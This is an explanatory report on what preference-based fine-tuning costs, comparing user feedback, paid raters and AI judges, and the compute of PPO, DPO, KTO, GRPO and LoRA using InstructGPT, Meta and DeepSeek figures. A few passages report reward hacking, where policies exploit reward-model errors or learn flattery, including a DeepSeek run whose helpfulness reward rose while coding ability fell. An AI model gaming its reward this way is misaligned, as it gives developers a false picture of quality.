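Human judgements still have a market. Lambert recommends that new teams start with AI feedback, but reports that leading laboratories regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Some researchers have people judge the difficult cases and a model judge the rest.

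### What free judgements cost to collect

Han and colleagues did not publish the number of messages they logged, but at a rate of 0.1 percent, the 100,000 hearts they used to train their reward model imply about 100 million messages. If a filter had discarded a fifth of the hearts as careless or dishonest, Meta would have needed 125 million messages to keep 100,000 hearts, or 1,250 messages for every usable heart.

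The table shows how long a product would take to collect 100,000 reactions if it produced 100,000 AI messages or suggestions a day and users reacted at the rates reported for other products.

| Feedback | Share that receive it | Messages or suggestions needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in Meta's chatbot | 0.1% | 100 million | 2.7 years |
| Thumb ratings in Google's coding assistant | 0.6% | 17 million | 5 to 6 months |
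| Thumb ratings in BlenderBot 3 | 4.5% | 2.2 million | 22 days |
| Accepted or rejected suggestions in a code editor | Nearly all | 100,000 | 1 day |

A company that needs 2.7 years to fill its dataset will have changed its model many times by then, so the oldest heart reactions will be to answers the current model would no longer write.

Storage costs little, since 100 million messages at 20 kilobytes each take up two terabytes. Staff time costs more, because people have to design the form, remove personal data, look for false ratings and correct for selection bias. At $1 per judgement, paying raters to judge unrated messages would cost about $6,200 for a sample as large as Meta's 6,207 messages from BlenderBot 3.

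Some companies have to do part of this work anyway. Frik and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform in use. If a company already collects this data, training on the feedback adds less to its costs.

User data can also be worth money to others. According to industry insiders cited in 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of user behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. These records contain far more than a thumb rating, and buyers may pay less than the asking price. Still, a developer without users cannot assume that buying user data will be cheaper than hiring raters.

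### The cost of mistakes

A reward based on user reactions has to be tested on live users, and because reactions are rare, the tests must be large. Meta showed each version of its chatbot at least a million prompts. With only 100,000 prompts per version, the original would have received about 100 hearts and the version weighted most heavily toward hearts about 128. Chance would produce a gap that large about 6 percent of the time, so Meta's 28 percent improvement would have missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The smaller 9.7 percent improvement would have been indistinguishable from noise.

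A company also needs tests for faults that user reactions do not reveal, such as the repeated goodbyes of Meta's chatbot. If the tests miss a fault, the company may have to withdraw the model. OpenAI has not published what withdrawing its GPT-4o update cost, and thumb ratings were only one of the likely causes, so the share of that cost due to user feedback is unknown. Paid raters and AI judges can also reward flattery, but a company can change their instructions, which it cannot do with users.

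### Who saves money

Suppose that collecting and checking user feedback costs a company $500,000 a year, and that a paid comparison costs $2 with overheads. User feedback is then cheaper if users supply more than 250,000 useful judgements a year. That would take 250 million messages at Meta's rate of hearts, or 5.6 million at BlenderBot's rate of thumb ratings. The calculation favours user feedback because it treats a heart as equal to a comparison between two answers.

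AI feedback is much harder to beat on price. At a cent per judgement, $500,000 buys 50 million judgements. Collecting that many from users would take 50 billion messages at Meta's rate. A language model is the better choice for a company that wants only cheap labels. User feedback is worth its cost when it contains information that neither raters nor models have, such as whether people kept the code they were given.

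User feedback could therefore plausibly lower the cost of training for large consumer services and busy coding tools, especially where every suggestion produces a reaction, but this saving has not been proven. Meta used heart reactions from users but still relied on paid judgements for its helpfulness and safety rewards. For a start-up, a university or a company with a few thousand users, collecting enough reactions to train a reward model would usually cost more than using AI feedback checked against a small set of human judgements.

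## What the computing costs, compared with other fine-tuning, 2022–2026

In training on human preferences, computing has usually cost less than collecting the human feedback. OpenAI's reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 1.6 percent as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. At rental prices in October 2026, the same number of operations would cost about $10,000 to $13,000, while the rankings alone would cost at least $33,000 at Lambert's prices. Some companies now spend far more on reinforcement learning, but as far as published figures show, the growth has come mainly from training on tasks that a program can check.

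### Where InstructGPT's computing went

Ouyang and colleagues give three figures for the models with 175 billion parameters.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

PPO took about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning. Most of that probably went to training on pretraining text rather than to reinforcement learning. For every answer the policy wrote, OpenAI also trained it on eight passages from GPT-3's pretraining data, about 2 million passages in total. If every passage filled the roughly 2,000 tokens the model could read at a time, training on them alone took about 50 petaflop/s-days.

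The table's estimate for the rest uses the same method and assumes that each of the 256,000 prompts and its answer together also came to the maximum of 2,000 tokens.

| Work | Model | Operations per token | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and writing answers | Policy, 175B | 350 billion | 2.1 |
| Calculating the KL penalty | Starting model, 175B | 350 billion | 2.1 |
| Updating the policy on its answers | Policy, 175B | 1.05 trillion | 6.2 |
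| Scoring answers, and running and updating the value function | Two 6B models | 60 billion | 0.4 |
| Updating the policy on pretraining text | Policy, 175B | 1.05 trillion | 49.8 |

The total is close to OpenAI's 60 petaflop/s-days. The same assumption reproduces the figure for supervised fine-tuning, since 16 passes over 12,725 examples of 2,000 tokens each take 4.9 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI may therefore have counted every example at full length, although many requests and answers are much shorter. On this estimate, reinforcement learning took about 11 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice as much as supervised fine-tuning, and the other 50 went to protecting the model's older abilities.

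OpenAI's figures cover one run of each kind. The researchers tried five learning rates for the 175B supervised model, which would have taken about 25 petaflop/s-days in total if every run had finished. Training the 6B reward model for a single pass through the rankings added at most 0.25 petaflop/s-days. Ouyang and colleagues write that their total spending, including experiments and data collection, was a fraction of what GPT-3 cost to train, but they don't give the fraction.

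### Tuning against size

Ouyang and colleagues concluded from these figures and the raters' preferences that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

With another 60 petaflop/s-days of pretraining, OpenAI could have used the same text to train a model with about 178 billion parameters, 1.6 percent more than GPT-3. Raters would almost certainly not have preferred that model to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, the rate at which they preferred the 175B InstructGPT.

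If the 1.3B model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, its pretraining took about 27 petaflop/s-days, and by the method used in the table its feedback training added about 0.8. Raters preferred it to GPT-3, though by this estimate it had used about 1/130 as much computing in total. Nearly half of the 0.8 was used for the reward model and value function, each more than four times the size of the policy.

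Raters' preferences are only one measure, though, and the small model still scored far below GPT-3 on most standard tests. GPT-3 also made inefficient use of its pretraining computing. According to scaling formulas that DeepMind published in 2022, a model with about 15 billion parameters could predict text as well as GPT-3 with a third of the computing, if it trained on more text. The first 60 petaflop/s-days of tuning were probably the most useful. A company cannot keep improving a model by tuning it for longer, because a policy trained against an imperfect reward model eventually learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

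### Why PPO is slow and needs so much memory

For every answer it learns from, PPO has to do five things:

1. The policy writes the answer, one token at a time.
2. The reward model scores it.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, calculates how probable the answer used to be, which the KL penalty requires.
4. The value function predicts the reward.
5. The training system updates the policy and the value function.

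A chip takes longer to write text than to process finished text, even for the same number of operations. It can process all the tokens of a finished text together, but it has to write new text one token at a time, reading the model's parameters from memory again for each token. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At those rates, one petaflop/s-day on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, takes 69 to 162 GPU-hours in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning and 121 to 485 GPU-hours in reinforcement learning.

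Memory is the other difficulty. A model that only runs needs about 2 bytes per parameter. A model in training needs about 16 with OpenAI's settings, because the system also stores a more precise copy of each parameter, the latest gradient and two running averages that the optimiser uses. For the 175B InstructGPT, that gives:

- 2,800 gigabytes for the policy,
- 350 gigabytes for the reference model,
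- 12 gigabytes for the reward model, and
- 96 gigabytes for the value function.

The total of about 3,260 gigabytes would require at least 41 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, compared with 35 for supervised fine-tuning. The difference is small because OpenAI used 6B models for the reward and the value function. If both had been as large as the policy, the total would have been 6,300 gigabytes, requiring at least 79 processors.

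The models don't all have to occupy the processors at once. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on a model trained to reason, describes a system that moves each model to ordinary memory or disk when its part of the cycle ends. This frees the processors' expensive memory, but moving the data adds time.

### What each alternative removes

**Supervised fine-tuning** needs only the policy and a set of good answers, and the answers are often the main cost. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) prices a mathematics example for supervised fine-tuning at the cost of having a frontier model write the solution, whereas in reinforcement learning the developer pays for the policy to write several attempts and then to be trained on them. The same paper puts the cost of pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens at about $26,000.

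**Choosing the best of several samples** can avoid training the policy altogether. The model writes, say, four drafts of an email, and the reward model picks one. Chai uses this method in its chatbots. The extra drafts take more computing on every request. For a 175B policy and a 6B reward model, writing three extra 160-token drafts and scoring all four takes about 176 trillion operations. After about 30 million emails, the extra computing would exceed the 60 petaflop/s-days of InstructGPT's PPO run. Below that volume, sampling uses less computing, provided the results are equally good.

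**DPO and KTO** train on existing answers, so they need neither a reward model nor a value function, and the policy generates no text during training. Both methods still compare the policy with its starting model. With DPO, a developer can calculate the starting model's probabilities once, store them, and remove that model from memory.

**GRPO**, or group relative policy optimization, keeps the writing and scoring but drops the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same request, and each answer's advantage is

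A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where r_i is the reward for answer i. Suppose the policy writes 16 drafts of the 50-word email, and a program gives 1 to the four that keep to the limit and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each short draft has an advantage of 1.73 and each long one −0.58. The group average does the job of the value function's prediction. If all 16 drafts succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the rewards, although the developer has paid for 16 drafts.

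**LoRA** (low-rank adaptation) changes which parameters the system trains, and developers can combine it with any of these methods. It freezes the original model and adds two thin matrices alongside each large one. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. Two added matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 contain 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many, and only these need the extra 14 bytes each for training. Training still has to run the whole model forward and backward, so LoRA saves much more memory than time. In DPO, PPO or GRPO, the system can also switch off the added matrices to recover the starting model, so it doesn't need a separate reference copy.

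The table applies these rules to one request for a 160-token email. The policy and every other model have 7 billion parameters each. The memory column leaves out intermediate results, and the last column leaves out the prompt and any earlier work to collect data or train the reward model. Real runs would measure higher than these calculated minimums.

| Method | Models in memory | Gigabytes | New answers? | Data needed | Trillion operations |
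|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | 112 | No | Good answers | 6.7 |
| The same with LoRA | Policy | 14.5 | No | Good answers | 4.5 |
| Best of 4, without training the policy | Policy, reward | 28 | Yes, in use | Judgements for a reward model | 17.9 for every request |
| Training on the best of 4 | Policy, reference, reward | 140 | Yes | Judgements for a reward model | 26.9 |
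| DPO | Policy, reference | 126 | No | Pairs of answers | 17.9 |
| KTO | Policy, reference | 126 | No | Single ratings | 13.4 |
| PPO, 1 answer | Policy, reference, reward, value | 252 | Yes | Judgements for a reward model | 22.4 |
| GRPO, 16 answers | Policy, reference, reward | 140 | Yes | Judgements for a reward model | 215 |
| GRPO, 16 answers checked by a program | Policy, reference | 126 | Yes | Tasks with checkable answers | 179 |

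GRPO needs 13.4 trillion operations per answer, 40 percent fewer than PPO, but its total here is high because of the 16 answers. The saving comes from dropping the value function, so it depends on that function's size. Dropping the 6B value function from the 175B InstructGPT would have saved less than 1 percent of the computing and 3 percent of the memory.

The amount of computing depends as much on the number of passes as on the method. OpenAI's 16 passes of supervised fine-tuning would take 107 trillion operations for this one email, nearly five times as many as PPO takes for a single answer.

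*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) studies how best to divide a fixed compute budget when training with GRPO and LoRA on mathematics problems. It separately counts the compute used to generate responses, update the model and score the responses. The best division varied with model size, budget, reward type and final test. A method that uses most of its compute on the reward model can be a good choice for one goal and wasteful for another.

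### Quality beside cost

InstructGPT is the clearest example of what a gain in quality costs. Raters preferred the 175B model after PPO to the supervised one 73 percent of the time, and the PPO model took about 55 petaflop/s-days more computing to train. That is roughly $9,000 to $12,000 at October 2026 prices if each chip runs at 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A company with millions of users would readily pay this, but a research group with one processor might not have enough memory to run PPO.

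DPO saved computing without reducing quality in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, and KTO roughly matched DPO after supervised fine-tuning. But these results cover modestly sized models and mostly short answers, and don't establish that DPO is better in general.

Comparisons with PPO also depend on how carefully researchers tune it. Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model that activates 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters. They tested two values of λ, a setting that controls how far PPO relies on the value function's predictions in place of the final reward. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most public PPO software, but nearly caught up when they raised it to 1.

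DeepSeek's case for GRPO was therefore mostly about cost. Without it, the company would have had to train a large value function and spend more computing on finding good settings. Long reasoning also makes the final reward harder for a value function to predict from a partial answer, because the model may later contradict what it has written so far.

A developer can also pay for reinforcement learning once, then train other models to imitate the result. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 805,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning generated by a model it had trained with GRPO. At an average of 5,355 tokens per example, training a 7-billion-parameter model for two or three passes over the data takes about 4 to 6 petaflop/s-days, or perhaps $700 to $1,300 at October 2026 prices. This excludes the much larger cost of producing the model that generated the reasoning.

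### Meta's run in dollars

Meta trained with heart reactions for one to two days, using 6,144 to 12,288 GPU-hours on H100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October 2026 price at $2.74 per GPU-hour in completed rentals from specialised cloud companies and at a provisional median of $3.53 in advertised offers.

| Price per GPU-hour | One day | Two days |
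|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | $16,800 | $33,700 |
| $3.53 | $21,700 | $43,400 |

Renting the processors for one run would therefore cost about $17,000 to $43,000. If each of the three versions Meta tested took one such run, the experiment cost $51,000 to $130,000. Meta owns many of its processors and probably paid less. Prices have also changed since October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rental prices rose in the week to 28 November.

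The hearts accounted for little of this. Han and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for helpfulness and 8-billion-parameter models for safety and hearts. For each token of answer length, the 70B policy needs 560 billion operations to write four answers, 140 billion for the KL penalty and 420 billion to update on the best answer. Scoring the four answers adds another 560 billion with the helpfulness model but only 64 billion with the heart classifier. Scoring therefore takes a third of the computation on a helpfulness prompt and about 5 percent on a heart prompt.

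Training the heart classifier was cheaper still. If the million examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 0.56 petaflop/s-days of computing and cost roughly $100. Collecting the 100 million messages the examples came from was harder than training the classifier.

Feedback from a live product can even reduce the computing. When Cursor trains on suggestions that customers accepted or rejected, the policy has already written them, and the customers' reactions replace the reward model. By the rules in the table of methods, updating a 7-billion-parameter policy on one such email would take 6.7 trillion operations, compared with 22.4 trillion for PPO. The saving applies only while the suggestions come from the current model.

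### Reinforcement learning's growing share

DeepSeek quickly increased the share of its computing used for training after pretraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 for all later training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A month later, DeepSeek released R1. Training it from the same pretrained model took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. By December 2025, the company was spending more than 10 percent as much on later training as on pretraining, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

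| Model | Later training as a share of pretraining | Main source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.6% | A reward model trained on raters' rankings |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% | Not broken down |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 5.5% | Programs that check answers |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | More than 10% | Programs that check answers, and a model as judge for general tasks |
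| Composer 1.5, 2026 | More than 100% | Mainly simulated programming tasks |

The DeepSeek-V3 figure of 5,000 GPU-hours understates the computing involved, because V3 learned some of its reasoning by imitating R1's predecessors, and the figure doesn't include their training. The Composer figure comes from an article by a software vendor, Digital Applied. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor disclosed using more computing on reinforcement learning than the base model's pretraining had taken. Cursor started from a model that another company had pretrained, so it could put most of its budget into later training.

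All these figures leave out experiments, which can affect the total cost more than the choice of algorithm does. DeepSeek, for example, first tried its method on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips whose use is not counted in R1's total. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that most R&D compute spending at companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai goes to work other than final training runs.

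Growth on this scale is possible because training on problems with checkable answers can use so much computing. The first R1 model, R1-Zero, learned from mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could verify. At each of 10,400 steps, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. R1-Zero's answers could also be longer, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and later 65,536, compared with about 1,000 for InstructGPT.

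DeepSeek used no reward model for these problems. It had found that a policy learns to exploit a reward model during long training, and retraining the reward model would have required more computing. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

The final R1 used human-style preferences much more sparingly. Its last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps and used rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400. Using these rewards for more steps risked reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek-V3, rather than human raters, judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the helpfulness reward model.

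Even if the last stage had used all 41,000 GPU-hours of R1's own training, and every step had taken equally long, the final 400 steps would have used about 9,600 GPU-hours, less than 7 percent of the project's 147,000.

Those few steps had a large effect on the tests that imitate human preferences, as the next table shows. An earlier round of reinforcement learning, focused on reasoning, had improved mathematics results much more than those steps did.

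| Test | Change in the round focused on reasoning | Change in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 59.0 to 74.0 | 78.1 to 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 50.1 to 55.8 | 62.1 to 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 to 73.2 | 75.6 to 92.3 |

The last stage also included reasoning problems. GPT-4 Turbo judged both preference tests, so the gains may partly reflect similar preferences in two language models. Still, more computing on problems with checked answers evidently did not replace training on preferences.

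Nobody outside DeepSeek can separate the cost of training DeepSeek-V3.2 on human preferences from the cost of its other reinforcement learning, because the company merged reasoning, tool use and human preferences into a single stage of GRPO. DeepSeek reports using more than 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts for tool use, with rewards set by fixed rules. For general requests, a language model grades each answer against criteria written for that prompt. If V3.2's pretraining used about as much computing as V3's, its later training took at least 270,000 GPU-hours, more than 50 times as many as V3's later training.

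How far reinforcement learning's share of total computing should rise is uncertain. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to small models and found that the best share rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million. Somewhat higher or lower shares gave similar results. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, so the trend may not continue. Epoch AI cautions that public data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited, and argues that for tasks a model can already solve with enough attempts, extra computing often helps more when the model is answering than in further training.

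The computing used to train on preferences has not grown comparably in the published cases. On H100s running at 4 × 10^14 operations per second, InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3's later training took 5,000, Meta's run with hearts 6,144 to 12,288, and R1's steps with preference rewards at most about 9,600. The models and chips differ, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have not published comparable figures for their current models. But at $2.74 per GPU-hour, none of these runs would cost more than about $34,000, which would buy only 34,000 human comparisons at $1 each.
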